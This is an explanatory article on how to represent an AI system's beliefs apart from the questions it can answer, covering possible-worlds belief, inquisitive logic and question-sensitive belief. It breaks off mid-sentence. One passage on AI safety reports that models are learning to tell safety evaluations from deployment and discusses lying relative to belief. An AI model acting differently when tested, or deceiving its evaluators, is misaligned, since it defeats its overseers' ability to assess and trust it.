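# How to represent what an AI system believes separately from the questions it can answer

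## What is the difference between believing something and being able to answer a question?

An agent believes something when it takes the world to be that way, and it can answer a question when it can give a correct reply. People often use questions to test beliefs, as a teacher does by setting an exam to find out what a pupil believes about the French Revolution. But a pupil can guess the right answer without believing it, or forget a date during the exam and remember it afterwards. Logicians, philosophers of mind and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have all tried to describe belief and answering separately, and most of them start from a model of belief that dates from the 1960s.

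*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model may correctly answer that the rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. Any account of whether the model believes that Oasis started at the Boardwalk has to explain both the correct answer and the failure. The standard model of belief does not distinguish directions, so it cannot describe the language model as believing the fact only in the direction from band to club.

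### The classical model

The standard model begins with possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way things could be, which makes every statement in the language under discussion true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) works through a small case. Zoe wants to feed the hens, but only if there is no dog in the yard. Two statements matter to her, and they yield four worlds:

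| World | Hen in the yard | Dog in the yard |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes |
| w2 | yes | no |
| w3 | no | yes |
| w4 | no | no |

Zoe cannot see the yard. The hen clucks all the time and the dog never barks, so she can tell that the hen is there but not whether the dog is. Her information rules out w3 and w4 and leaves w1 and w2 open.

A proposition, on this approach, is the set of worlds in which a statement is true. "There is a hen in the yard" corresponds to {w1, w2}, and "there is a dog in the yard" to {w1, w3}. A body of information is a set of worlds too, namely the worlds it leaves open; Ciardelli, in *Inquisitive Logic*, calls such a set an information state. The fewer worlds it contains, the more information it carries. Belief then takes one line, which Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, trace to the philosophers Jaakko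 Hintikka and Robert Stalnaker. Let B be the set of worlds compatible with everything the agent believes. Then:

the agent believes P if and only if B ⊆ P,

that is, if P is true in every world in B. Zoe's B is {w1, w2}, so she believes that there is a hen. She believes neither that there is a dog nor that there isn't, because B contains one world of each kind. The actual world need not be in B. If the clucking comes from a loudspeaker and the yard is empty, Zoe simply has a false belief.

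In the theory that Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof put forward in 1984, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* sets out, a question is a partition, which divides all the worlds into cells that do not overlap, one for each complete answer. "Is there a dog in the yard?" divides the four worlds into {w1, w3} and {w2, w4}. "Which of the two animals are in the yard?" has four cells of one world each. An information state settles a question when it lies wholly inside one cell. Zoe's state settles the question about the hen and leaves the question about the dog open. Suppose a neighbour then tells her that the hen and the dog are never out together. That removes w1 and leaves only w2. A single world lies inside one cell of any partition, so Zoe's information now settles every question about the two animals. In the model, she now believes that the dog is away, although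 the neighbour never said so.

Some questions can't be represented as partitions. One example is "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" The natural answers are "if Ann comes, Bill comes" and "if Ann comes, Bill doesn't". Read as material conditionals, both are true in any world where Ann stays at home, so the answers overlap, which the cells of a partition can't do. Logicians handle such cases with a more general relation between information and questions, called support, but partitions are enough for the points that follow.

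In the classical model, B already determines which questions the agent has settled, because one can check any question by comparing its cells with B. A separate representation of what the agent can answer is therefore useful only where real agents depart from the model.

### Logical omniscience

They depart from it almost at once. To say that P entails Q is to say that every world where P is true is a world where Q is true, or P ⊆ Q. Hence:

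1. If an agent believes P, then B ⊆ P.
2. If P also entails Q, then P ⊆ Q, so B ⊆ Q, and the agent believes Q.

The argument applies however clever the agent is and however long it has had to think. In this model, every agent therefore believes everything that follows from its beliefs, a property known as logical omniscience. Mathematics is the worst case because a mathematical truth holds in every possible world. The set of worlds where it holds therefore contains any B, so every agent believes every theorem. The model also treats two statements that are true in the same worlds as a single belief. Kipper and colleagues give the example of Chip, who believes that the security code on his bank card is 107. Since 107 is the 28th prime number in every world, the model implies that Chip also believes his code is prime and that it is the 28th prime, though he has presumably never thought about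 the latter.

Hintikka noticed the problem in the 1962 book that laid the field's foundations. He conceded that one cannot infer "he knows that q" from "he knows that p" just because q follows from p, as the person may not see that it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first blamed ordinary usage rather than the formalism. That defence is hard to extend to models of actual reasoners. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) applies the objection to both humans and computers, since both reason under practical limits. A computer that stores the axioms of a theory still has to derive the theorems, which takes time and memory.

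One reason to keep the model is that it gets a great deal right. Someone who comes to believe that they left their keys on the table will usually also believe, without further effort, that the keys are not in their pocket. Kipper and colleagues also describe a driver who swerves to avoid a moose. The driver surely believes that the moose is larger than a golf ball, despite never having compared the two. If beliefs were sentences written somewhere in the head, one of the driver's would have to be about golf balls. A better theory should keep the result about the moose and drop the one about the 28th prime, but it is not obvious how.

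The Oasis case is an awkward one. Suppose that B contains only worlds in which Oasis, and no other famous band, played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Then B lies inside one cell of "Where did Oasis first play?" and one cell of "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?", so an agent with that B has settled both questions. (B has to exclude other famous bands because the second question assumes that only one started there, and the fact about Oasis doesn't guarantee that.) If a language model answers one question and fails the other, then either no such B describes it, or it has such a B and cannot always turn it into an answer.

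### Four senses of "can resolve a question"

Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "can resolve a question", which has at least four meanings.

In the most minimal sense, an agent can answer a question if its present information settles the question. This is a relation between a set of worlds, which represents the information, and a partition, which represents the question, so it doesn't depend on anyone's abilities. In Ciardelli's example of a six-sided die, the information that the roll was even and the information that it was a five or a six together settle what the roll was, even if no one ever combines them.

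An agent may also be able to compute the answer from the information it has. Kipper and colleagues use chess to illustrate the gap between having that information and having the answer. A competent player sees the position and knows the rules, which together determine whether a player can force checkmate. The player may even know a procedure for finding out by working through all the continuations. In many positions that would take far too long, so the player has no belief either way. The obstacle is the time the computation takes, not the amount of information in the answer. Whether there is a forced checkmate is one bit of information, while the position takes about 133 bits to specify and a player can read it off the board.

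A third meaning of being able to answer a question is that some way of asking it brings out the answer. Chip may be able to pick his code from a multiple-choice list, even one that includes "none of the above", but be unable to write it in a blank. He may also forget it under stress or when loud music is playing. These are failures of recall rather than calculation, and the Oasis case looks like another. This meaning is the easiest to satisfy by accident, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and a leading question can supply the answer.

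Finally, an agent may be able to find an answer by gathering evidence. Ciardelli calls a question experimental if someone can settle it directly by performing an experiment, and the answers to a set of experimental questions may together determine the answer to another. What an agent can find out this way depends on the equipment it has. A chatbot with a web search tool can find out which band started at the Boardwalk, but we can infer little from its success about what it believed before it searched.

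Ciardelli has a good argument for keeping this sense separate from the first. Imagine a machine that rolls a die out of sight, then shows a red light for a one, a green light for a six and a yellow light for anything else. The machine reveals that the roll was even only when it shows the green light, so anyone who learns from it that the roll was even also learns that it was high, meaning a five or a six. But "the roll was even" does not entail "the roll was high", since a two is even. If we defined what information settles by what someone could learn, a connection that holds only because of how the machine works would count as a law of logic.

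Information *settles* a question if it determines the answer, whether or not anyone can work the answer out. A system *can answer* a question if it produces a correct answer when asked, under stated conditions of prompt, time and computation. The chess player's information settles whether there is a forced mate, but the player may be able to answer with a week and a computer and not in the two minutes left on the clock.

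### Belief, assertion and storage

A language model is a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, or weight, and training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The weights make up most of the model's parameters, which normally stay fixed while people use it. The network also computes numbers called activations as it processes a text, and these change with every input. From the user's text, called the prompt, the network computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

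Because of that random draw, the same question can get different answers on different runs, so a single reply is weak evidence. Calderon and colleagues drew eight replies to each question and calculated the share of gradable replies that were correct. Some models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they reply, which gives them more computation and can change which questions they can answer.

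*Storage* of a fact means that the parameters contain something from which the model can reproduce it. Calderon and colleagues test for this by showing a model the opening of the Wikipedia passage that contains the fact and checking whether it supplies the missing name. Models often pass that test and then fail a plain question about the same fact. Even correct answers to plain questions don't show what the parameters hold. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that cure the reversal curse by having a model fill in masked words. It found little sign that the resulting models had one representation of each fact; the forward and reverse directions looked like two separate entries. Most chatbots learn mainly by predicting the next word, so the result may not carry over to them, but it shows that correct answers in both directions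 need not come from a single stored fact. A model can also believe something it has not stored, as in the example of the moose and the golf ball.

A speaker can say a sentence without asserting it. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true but is absurd to assert. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the second half of the sentence takes back what the first half conveyed. The absurdity goes away if the speaker is reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adds the second half as a comment. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presented both situations to 12 language models and asked whether what the speaker said made sense. The models' acceptance of such sentences was 40 percentage points higher on average when the speaker was reading aloud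 than when the speaker was asserting, and 53 points higher when the models reasoned first. For an ordinary sentence, the differences were 15 and 6 points.

So the models' judgements do distinguish asserting from reciting. But they were judging a fictional speaker called Robin, and their written reasoning suggests they were recalling a well-known puzzle more than thinking about Robin's state of mind. It is a separate question whether a model's own output is an assertion, a recitation or a line in a role it is playing, and the wording alone does not settle it.

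It is risky to equate a belief with any one reply. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat belief as a latent variable, a quantity that can't be observed directly and must be inferred from many observations. Each answer or decision is then a noisy measurement of the belief. They conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs in this sense, at least in the settings they examined.

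This separation has practical consequences for AI safety. If a tester asks a model for a step in making a dangerous pathogen and gets a wrong answer, the tester learns only that the model fails on that prompt. The parameters may still hold the step, and a different wording or a longer chain of thought may bring it out, so a list of the model's answers may understate what it holds. The answers can also misrepresent what the model believes. Smolin and Wilder note that evaluators define deception relative to belief. A false answer is a mistake if the model believes it and may be a lie if it does not, and the text can be identical in both cases. Testers also can't assume that a model answers the same way under test as in use. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing on the larger report of that name, lists among the main findings that models are learning to tell safety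 evaluations from real deployment.

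## How can one logic cover both statements and questions?

In standard logic, premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every possible world where the premises are true. Questions don't fit this definition, because "What did the die land on?" is neither true nor false in any world. Inquisitive logic, a field in which the logician Ivano Ciardelli has done much of the work, replaces truth with support. A sentence is supported by an information state, which is a set of worlds, rather than by a single world. An information state supports a statement if it establishes the statement, and supports a question if it settles the question. Because support applies to both statements and questions, a single definition of entailment can cover both.

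### From truth to support

For statements, the change makes no difference to what follows from what. Ciardelli requires the following link, which he calls the Truth-Support Bridge:

a state s supports a statement α if and only if α is true at every world in s.

If s contains only one world w, then s supports α exactly when α is true at w, so truth and support can each be defined in terms of the other. Suppose β is true wherever α is. If s supports α, then α is true throughout s, so β is too, and s supports β. Conversely, if every state that supports α supports β, then this holds for one-world states, so β is true wherever α is. Classical logic is therefore unchanged.

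The propositional system, known as InqB, has simple sentences such as p and q, a symbol ⊥ for contradiction, and three connectives. These are the conditions under which a state s supports each kind of formula:

- p: p is true at every world in s.
- ⊥: s is empty.
- φ ∧ ψ ("and"): s supports φ and s supports ψ.
- φ → ψ ("if"): every subset of s that supports φ also supports ψ.
- φ ⩔ ψ (inquisitive disjunction): s supports φ or s supports ψ.

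The last connective, ⩔, is new and forms questions. The formula p ⩔ q stands for the question whether p or q, and a state s settles it only if s supports p or supports q. Ordinary "or", written ∨, is weaker, since it requires only that at least one of the two be true in each world in s. If p is true only in half the worlds in s and q is true only in the other half, s supports the statement p ∨ q but does not settle the question p ⩔ q. Negation ¬φ is short for φ → ⊥, and a yes-or-no question ?p is short for p ⩔ ¬p.

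These clauses imply that support is persistent, meaning that if a state supports a formula, so does every subset of that state. Adding information only removes worlds, so a resolved question stays resolved. The clauses also imply that the empty state, which represents contradictory information, supports every formula.

The clause for "if" also covers the question that partitions could not represent, "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" If we write a for "Ann is coming" and b for "Bill is coming", the question is a → ?b. A state supports it if Bill comes in all of the state's worlds where Ann comes, or in none of them. The question's two weakest answers are a → b and a → ¬b, which overlap, as the definition of support allows.

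An older alternative identifies a question with the set of its answers. Ciardelli (2017), in *Question Meaning = Resolution Conditions*, objects that this makes it hard to say when one question entails another. Anyone who learns Alice's phone number learns whether it ends in a 6, so the first question should entail the second. But the answers to the first are propositions of the form "her number is such and such", and the answers to the second are "it ends in a 6" and "it doesn't", so neither set includes the other. If a question's meaning is instead the set of states that settle it, one question entails another when its set is included in the other's. Every state that settles the number also settles whether it ends in a 6, so the entailment holds. Partitions also capture this entailment, but they can't handle the question about Ann and Bill.

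### Three questions about a die

Suppose a die has landed out of sight. There are six worlds, which we can call 1 to 6 after the number on top. Ciardelli's main example uses three questions:

- *Parity*: was the roll odd or even? A state settles it if it lies inside {1, 3, 5} or inside {2, 4, 6}.
- *Range*: was the roll low (1 or 2), middle (3 or 4) or high (5 or 6)? A state settles it if it lies inside {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}.
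- *Outcome*: what was the roll? A state settles it if it contains no more than one world.

| Information | State | Parity | Range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | open | open | open |
| the roll was odd | {1, 3, 5} | settled | open | open |
| the roll was low | {1, 2} | open | settled | open |
| the roll was prime | {2, 3, 5} | open | open | open |
| the roll was a five | {5} | settled | settled | settled |

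The state {1, 3, 5} supports every statement that is true in all three of its worlds, such as "the roll was odd", "the roll was not a two" and "if the roll was low, it was a one". It also settles parity. It leaves range open because its worlds fall into three different ranges, and it leaves outcome open because it has more than one world.

Parity and range together entail outcome. Any state that settles both lies inside {1, 3, 5} or {2, 4, 6}, and also inside one of the three ranges. Each range contains one odd number and one even number, so the state contains at most one world and therefore settles outcome. Neither question alone entails outcome, as the rows for "odd" and "low" show.

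### Dependency

Ciardelli calls this relation dependency, meaning that the answers to some questions determine the answer to another. Dependencies are common outside logic. In a company's database, an employee's social security number should determine the surname, but the surname need not determine the number. In physics, the height from which a body falls determines how long it takes to reach the ground, if we ignore air resistance. Ciardelli observes that dependency is ordinary entailment with questions as its premises and conclusion. Before inquisitive logic, logicians who studied questions treated it as a separate relation.

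The same definition of entailment applies when only one side is a question. "The roll was a five" entails the question "Was the roll even or odd?", which means that the statement resolves the question. "Which even number was it?" entails "The roll was even", which means that the question presupposes the statement, because anything that settles the question also establishes that the roll was even.

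Formulas can also express dependencies. A state supports range → outcome exactly when range determines outcome within that state, which means the state contains at most one world from each range. The states {2, 3, 5} and {1, 3, 5} both qualify. For example, someone who knows only that the roll was prime can work out the roll once they learn its range. There are eight largest states that support the formula, because each of the three ranges contains two worlds to choose from. The formula is therefore itself a question, roughly "How does the outcome depend on the range?", and each of the eight states corresponds to a different answer.

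This describes partial progress precisely. The "prime" row of the table has three open questions, just like the row for no information. But the "prime" state supports range → outcome, and the state of no information does not. A list of the basic questions an agent has settled would not show this difference.

### Split

If a statement entails a question of the form φ ⩔ ψ, it entails φ or it entails ψ. Ciardelli calls this principle Split. In the die example, "the roll was low" entails neither "the roll was odd" nor "the roll was even", so by Split it doesn't settle parity. Split holds because supposing a statement removes the worlds where it is false and leaves a single state, which supports an inquisitive disjunction only if it supports one side of it.

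Split can fail when a premise is a question. Range is the inquisitive disjunction of low, middle and high, and it entails itself, but it entails none of the three. This is because supposing a question means supposing that we have some answer to it, without supposing any particular one. Split can also fail if only the sets of worlds that some agent could reach count as information states, rather than every set of worlds.

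### Informative and inquisitive content

A sentence can rule out worlds, pose a choice between answers, or do both. The standard definitions of "informative" and "inquisitive" use a formula's alternatives, which are the largest states that support it. *Inquisitive Logic as an Epistemic Logic of Knowing How*, by Wang, Wang and Wang (2022), calls a formula inquisitive in a model if it has at least two alternatives, and informative if some world lies in none of them.

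"The roll was odd" has a single alternative, {1, 3, 5}, so it is not inquisitive, but it is informative because it excludes 2, 4 and 6. Parity has two alternatives that together cover all six worlds, so it is inquisitive but not informative. "Which even number was it?" is inquisitive because it has three alternatives, {2}, {4} and {6}, and informative because it excludes the odd worlds. A tautology such as "the roll was odd or it wasn't" is neither informative nor inquisitive.

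Wang and colleagues follow an older convention in which a question is a formula that isn't informative, so "Which even number was it?" would not count as one. Ciardelli's book instead counts a formula as a statement if a state supports it exactly when it is true at every world in that state, and as a question otherwise. Under that definition, "Which even number was it?" is a question with a presupposition, which is closer to ordinary usage.

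### Why information fixes which questions are settled

In InqB, every formula φ has a finite set of resolutions, which are ordinary statements that spell out the ways of settling it. We can compute them from the structure of the formula:

- A formula without ⩔ has itself as its only resolution.
- The resolutions of φ ⩔ ψ are those of φ together with those of ψ.
- The resolutions of φ ∧ ψ are all the conjunctions of a resolution of φ with a resolution of ψ.
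- For φ → ψ, choose a resolution f(α) of ψ for each resolution α of φ, and join all the statements α → f(α) with "and". Each way of choosing gives one resolution.

?p has the resolutions p and ¬p, while ?p ∧ ?q has four, one for each combination of answers. The formula ?p → ?q also has four, including (p → q) ∧ (¬p → ¬q), which means that q is true exactly when p is.

The central theorem is that a state supports a formula if and only if it supports at least one of the formula's resolutions. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. The cases for ⩔ and ∧ follow directly from the support clauses, but the case for φ → ψ needs more argument.

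1. Suppose s supports φ → ψ, and take any resolution α of φ. Let t be the part of s where α is true.
2. Then t supports α, so by the induction hypothesis t supports φ. Since t is a subset of s, it also supports ψ.
3. By the induction hypothesis again, t supports some resolution β of ψ. So β is true at every world of s where α is, which means that s supports α → β.
4. Do this for every resolution α of φ. The conjunction of the resulting conditionals is a resolution of φ → ψ, and s supports it.

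Conversely, suppose s supports the conjunction of all the conditionals α → f(α). Any subset of s that supports φ supports some α, so it also supports f(α) and therefore ψ. So s supports φ → ψ.

Suppose that two agents have information states that support exactly the same statements, and that the first agent's state settles some question. By the theorem, that state supports a resolution of the question. The resolution is a statement, so the second agent's state supports it too and therefore settles the same question. The statements an agent's information establishes thus determine which questions it settles, so a separate list of questions would add no information.

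The language has far more questions than statements. With two simple sentences, p and q, one can write 167 formulas that differ in meaning, and only 16 of them are statements. With three, there are more than 5 × 10²² formulas, of which 256 are statements. Yet in the two-sentence case, the 16 statements distinguish any two states that the 167 formulas distinguish.

Once the language can talk about individual objects, the statements an agent accepts may not determine which questions its state settles. Suppose there are two boxes, one of which contains a prize, and the language has no names for the boxes. One agent knows which box has the prize, and the other knows only that exactly one of them does. The two possible worlds differ only in which box has the prize, so every sentence without question-forming symbols has the same truth value in both. The agents' states therefore support the same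 statements. But only the first agent's state settles "What is one box that contains a prize?", because that requires one particular box to contain a prize in every world the agent leaves open. The set of worlds an agent leaves open still determines which questions are settled, since support depends only on that set (given the model).

### Knowing, entertaining and wondering

An agent's information does not fix which questions the agent wants to settle. In 2015 Ciardelli and Floris Roelofsen published an epistemic logic, that is, a logic of knowledge, which keeps track of both. The models assign to an agent at each world w a set Σ(w) of information states, rather than a single state. Grilletti and Ciardelli (2024), in *Complexity of the Model Checking problem for inquisitive propositional and modal logic*, state two conditions on it: Σ(w) is not empty, and if it contains a state it contains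 every subset of that state. The states in Σ(w) are the ones in which the agent's issues would be settled. Taken together, their worlds make up the agent's current information, which we can call σ(w). The definitions are then:

- The agent *knows* φ at w if σ(w) supports φ.
- The agent *entertains* φ at w if every state in Σ(w) supports φ.
- The agent *wonders about* φ at w if it entertains φ and does not know φ.

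Here φ can be a statement or a question, so the same analysis covers "knows that the roll was odd" and "knows whether the roll was odd or even". The theorem about resolutions also applies here, so knowing the answer to a question means knowing one of its resolutions. To model belief instead of knowledge, we can let σ(w) exclude the actual world w, so that the agent may be wrong.

Suppose Ana and Ben know only that a die has been rolled. Ana has bet on whether the roll is odd or even, and Ben has bet on whether it is 1 or 2, 3 or 4, or 5 or 6. For Ana, Σ(w) consists of {1, 3, 5}, {2, 4, 6} and all their subsets. For Ben, it consists of {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and all their subsets. In both cases σ(w) is the full set of six worlds, so they know the same things. But Ana wonders about parity and Ben doesn't, because one of his states, {1, 2}, leaves parity open. If a friend tells Ana that the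 roll was odd, her Σ(w) shrinks to {1, 3, 5} and its subsets, so she knows the answer and no longer wonders about it.

Σ(w) therefore adds something to the agent's information, but it represents what the agent would like to find out rather than what it can answer. Ana may wonder about parity with no means of learning it. The definition of entertaining is also rather broad. If σ(w) settles a question, so does every subset of σ(w), so the agent entertains every question it has already settled. The driver who swerved to avoid the moose would count as entertaining the question whether a moose is larger than a golf ball, a result that theories tying belief to questions try to avoid.

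### Knowing how to resolve a question

Wang and colleagues connect support with knowledge in another way, reading "s supports φ" as "an agent whose information is s knows how to resolve φ". The idea comes from intuitionistic logic, in which asserting a mathematical statement means claiming to know how to prove it. They define an agent as knowing how to resolve φ if there is a particular resolution that the agent knows to hold.

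The order of "there is" and "knows" matters. If Ana knows only that the roll was odd, she knows that there is a correct answer to the question of range. But there is no answer that she knows to be correct, so she doesn't know how to resolve the question. The same distinction explains why inquisitive disjunction is stricter than ordinary "or". Knowing how to resolve p ⩔ q requires knowing p or knowing q.

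In this system each simple sentence has only one resolution, namely itself, so knowing how to resolve it just means knowing that it is true. This is less than the practical skill that "knowing how" may suggest. Wang and colleagues prove that one can eliminate the know-how operator and express everything with ordinary knowledge. The agent is also ideal, so even the chess player with two minutes left counts as knowing how to resolve whether there is a forced mate, because the rules and the position settle it. The know-how reading makes the logic more intuitive, but it doesn't bring us closer to representing what a limited reasoner can answer.

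### Questions an agent settles by acting

An agent may also settle a question by making one of its answers true. *Inquisitive Action Logic* (Ciardelli, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who make clay animals together. Alice moulds a cat, a dog or a cow while Bob picks red, blue or green without looking at what she is making. Alice determines the shape and Bob the colour, so there are nine possible results. If their brother Charlie asks for a red cat and gets a blue one, he should complain to Bob.

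Each action leaves a set of possible results. If Alice moulds a cat, these are the red cat, the blue cat and the green cat. An agent then *determines* a question if two conditions hold:

1. The set of all possible results doesn't settle the question.
2. For each action open to the agent, the set of results that the action leaves possible does settle it.

The shape is not the same in all nine results, but each of Alice's three actions fixes it, so she determines the shape. None of her actions fixes the colour. Older logics of action describe what an agent can force, for example that Alice can make sure the animal is a cat. But Alice determines which of several such facts comes about, and expressing that requires a question.

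Ciardelli points out that this has the same formal structure as wondering, except that the sets of results the agent's actions leave possible replace the states in Σ(w). But determining a question does not require knowing the answer. Someone who presses one of three unlabelled buttons may determine which light comes on without knowing which it will be. So the logic describes control over an answer, which is separate from both belief and the ability to reply. Ciardelli gives a complete list of axioms for the logic and shows that it is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can tell whether any given formula is valid.

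### What a computer can check

Much of the reasoning in the propositional system, InqB, can be automated. Ciardelli's book gives a proof system for it that is sound and complete, meaning that it proves all the entailments that hold and no others. It adds two rules to the usual rules of intuitionistic logic, with ⩔ as the disjunction. One is a rule for Split, and the other removes a double negation in front of a formula without ⩔. The second rule is restricted to such formulas because it fails for questions. For example, every state supports the tautology ¬¬?p, but many states leave the question ?p open.

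Proofs in this system contain instructions. For example, a proof that range determines outcome, given that the roll was prime, yields a procedure that turns "low" into "two", "middle" into "three" and "high" into "five", together with an ordinary proof of each step. A program that found such a proof would have a guarantee that the question about outcome has an answer, and a method for getting that answer from the range.

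We can also test validity mechanically by listing a formula's resolutions and checking each one with truth tables. The formula is valid if at least one resolution is. The test always ends because the list is finite, but the list can be long. Range has three resolutions and outcome has six, so range → outcome has 6³ = 216. Nesting such formulas makes the number grow very quickly.

A more everyday task is model checking, which means deciding whether a given state in a finite model supports a given formula. Grilletti and Ciardelli prove that this is PSPACE-complete, both for InqB and for the logic with the operators for knowing and entertaining. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with memory that grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the input. The complete problems are the hardest in that class, and every known method for them can take exponential time. The difficulty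 comes from the clause for →, which covers every subset of the state. A state with six worlds has 64 subsets, but one with a hundred worlds has about 10³⁰. If the "if" part is a statement, it is enough to check the one subset where that statement is true. Dependencies are hard to check because they have questions in the "if" part.

First-order logic adds quantifiers, so one can ask "Which students passed?" or "Who is one student who passed?" In *Inquisitive first-order logic is neither compact nor recursively axiomatizable*, Ciardelli and Kontinen (2026) solved a problem open since 2009 by proving that the inquisitive version is not recursively axiomatizable, meaning that no mechanical proof system yields all its valid formulas. They also proved that it is not compact, meaning that some conclusions follow from an infinite set of premises but not from any finite number of them. Ordinary first-order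 logic is both compact and recursively axiomatizable.

The proof uses two names, a and b, that can refer to different objects in different worlds. Each world then gives a pair of objects, so a set of worlds gives a set of pairs, which is a relation between objects. Call a model full if every possible pair occurs in some world. In a full model, every relation between objects corresponds to some set of worlds, so the clause for → in effect quantifies over all relations, which ordinary first-order logic cannot do. Ciardelli and Kontinen use this to write a formula η that holds in a full model exactly when the number of objects is finite. The formula relies on the fact that a collection is infinite exactly when all its members can be matched one-to-one with only some of them. For example, adding 1 matches the numbers 0, 1, 2, … with the numbers 1, 2, 3, …. A second formula, θ, holds exactly when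 a model isn't full.

Compactness then fails, because θ follows from an infinite set of premises but not from any finite part of it. The set contains η and the statements "there is at least one object", "there are at least two objects", and so on. If all of these hold, there are infinitely many objects, so the model can't be full, and θ follows. But any finite selection of them holds in some full model with finitely many objects, where θ fails.

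For the second result, let α be any ordinary first-order statement that doesn't mention a or b. Ciardelli and Kontinen show that, if identity between objects doesn't vary from world to world, α is true in all finite structures exactly when η → (α ⩔ θ) is valid. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. A program that listed the valid formulas of first-order inquisitive logic would let us list these statements, so no such program can exist.

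Automatic checking is therefore more limited than in ordinary first-order logic, where a program that searches through all proofs will eventually confirm any valid formula, though it may run forever on an invalid one. In first-order inquisitive logic, any correct prover will miss some entailments, however long it runs. Individual proofs are still as easy to check, and so, in principle, are finite models. If a system deals with a fixed, finite list of named objects, such as the employees in a database, one can replace "every" with a long conjunction and "which one" with a long inquisitive disjunction, then use the propositional methods again.

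Ciardelli and Kontinen trace the trouble to implications between questions rather than to the questions themselves. Such an implication means that some function maps answers to one question to answers to the other. Gianluca Grilletti had already shown that the logic is compact and has a complete proof system if only statements are allowed in the "if" part of a conditional. That fragment can still express "Which students passed?" and "Who is one student who passed?", but it can't use → to express that one question determines another. A different fragment keeps implications between questions but allows "Who is one …?" only in their "if" parts, and it also has both properties. It remains open whether the negative results hold for languages whose predicates all describe single objects, such as "is a student", rather than relations between objects.

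## Should belief be defined relative to a question?

In both the classical model and inquisitive logic, an agent's information determines which questions it has settled. Some philosophers have tried to loosen that link by redefining belief. In their theory of question-sensitive belief, an agent always believes a proposition as an answer to some question, and it can have the answer to one question while lacking the answer to another that the same information settles.

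*Questions in Action* (Hoek, 2022) traces the idea of defining belief relative to a question to Robert Stalnaker, who suggested it in 1991 as a way to avoid logical omniscience and quickly dropped it. Stalnaker thought it might suit expert systems and information booth staff, since their job is to answer questions. But a theory of belief has to explain rational action in general, and he couldn't see how this one would. Seth Yalcin later took up the idea, and Hoek has tried to explain how such beliefs guide action.

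### Pairs of questions and answers

On this approach, a belief state is a set of pairs. Each pair ⟨Q, A⟩ consists of a question Q, again modelled as a partition, and an answer A. A complete answer is a single cell of Q, and a partial answer is several cells joined together. "It is 5 July" completely answers "What is the date?", and "It is July" partly answers it. Kipper and colleagues state the rule for belief:

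an agent believes A relative to Q if and only if A is an answer to Q and the agent's belief state contains a pair ⟨Q, B⟩ with B ⊆ A.

Take Chip again, who believes that the security code on his bank card is 107. Three questions about the code matter here:

- *What is the code?* This has 1,000 cells, one for each code from 000 to 999.
- *Is the code 107?* This has two cells. One contains 107 and the other contains the remaining 999 codes.
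- *Is the code prime?* This also has two cells, with 168 codes in one and 832 in the other.

Suppose Chip has a view only on "Is the code 107?", and his answer is yes. "The code is prime" isn't an answer to that question, because no combination of its two cells contains exactly the prime codes. Chip has no view on "Is the code prime?" either, so under the rule he doesn't believe that his code is prime, whereas the classical model implied that he did.

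### Belief at a resolution

Yalcin treats the partition as a measure of how finely an agent distinguishes between possible worlds. Mandelkern (2026), in *Mind & Language*, illustrates this with Stalnaker's detective, who believes the butler did it and has completely overlooked the chauffeur. The detective has settled "Was it the butler or not?" but not "Was it the butler, the chauffeur or neither?". For Yalcin, deduction generally involves refining the partition until it can represent both the premises and the conclusion.

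A finer resolution takes more resources to represent. According to Kipper and colleagues, Yalcin measures these resources in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells, rounded up. "Is the code prime?" takes 1 bit and "What is the code?" takes 10. An agent with limited resources can't represent a partition that gives every world its own cell, so it will miss some consequences of what it believes.

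Mandelkern points out that Yalcin's examples all concern awareness, and that a simpler model might cover them. This model keeps the classical definition of belief but applies it only to questions the agent is aware of. King William III is a harder case for it. He believed that he would avoid war with France, but he had no concept of a nuclear war. Some people judge it false that he believed he would avoid a nuclear war with France. The simpler model makes the claim neither true nor false, while Yalcin's can make it false.

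### How a choice raises a question

Hoek begins with a puzzle. Juliet comes home to a note saying that someone called and sounded upset. Most of the phone number is smudged, but she recognises the last digits, 6300, as Romeo's and goes to see him. When no one answers the door, she runs to a phone booth, dials 212-529 and finds that she can't remember the rest. It is hard to explain why she went to his house unless she believes that his number ends in 6300, but if she believes that, she should be able to finish dialling.

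Hoek's solution is that Juliet faced two different questions. At home she could answer "Whose number ends in 6300?", but in the phone booth she couldn't answer "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?" The same account applies to a language model that can tell us where Oasis first played but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. It doesn't explain why the model can answer one question but not the other.

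To say which question a choice raises, Hoek represents each option by its value to the agent in every possible world. A choice raises a question Q if each option has the same value throughout each cell of Q, so that a complete answer to Q would tell the agent how every option would turn out. Suppose Chip's online payment goes through only if he types the right code. His choice of what to type raises "What is the code?". If a friend offers him a bet that the code isn't prime, his choice of whether to take it raises "Is the code prime?" and also "What is the code?", because the exact code would determine who wins.

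An agent that believes A relative to Q is then disposed to act on A whenever a choice raises Q. More precisely, it avoids any option that is worse than some alternative in every world where A is true. This principle has a consequence for Chip, if he believes that the code is 107 relative to "What is the code?":

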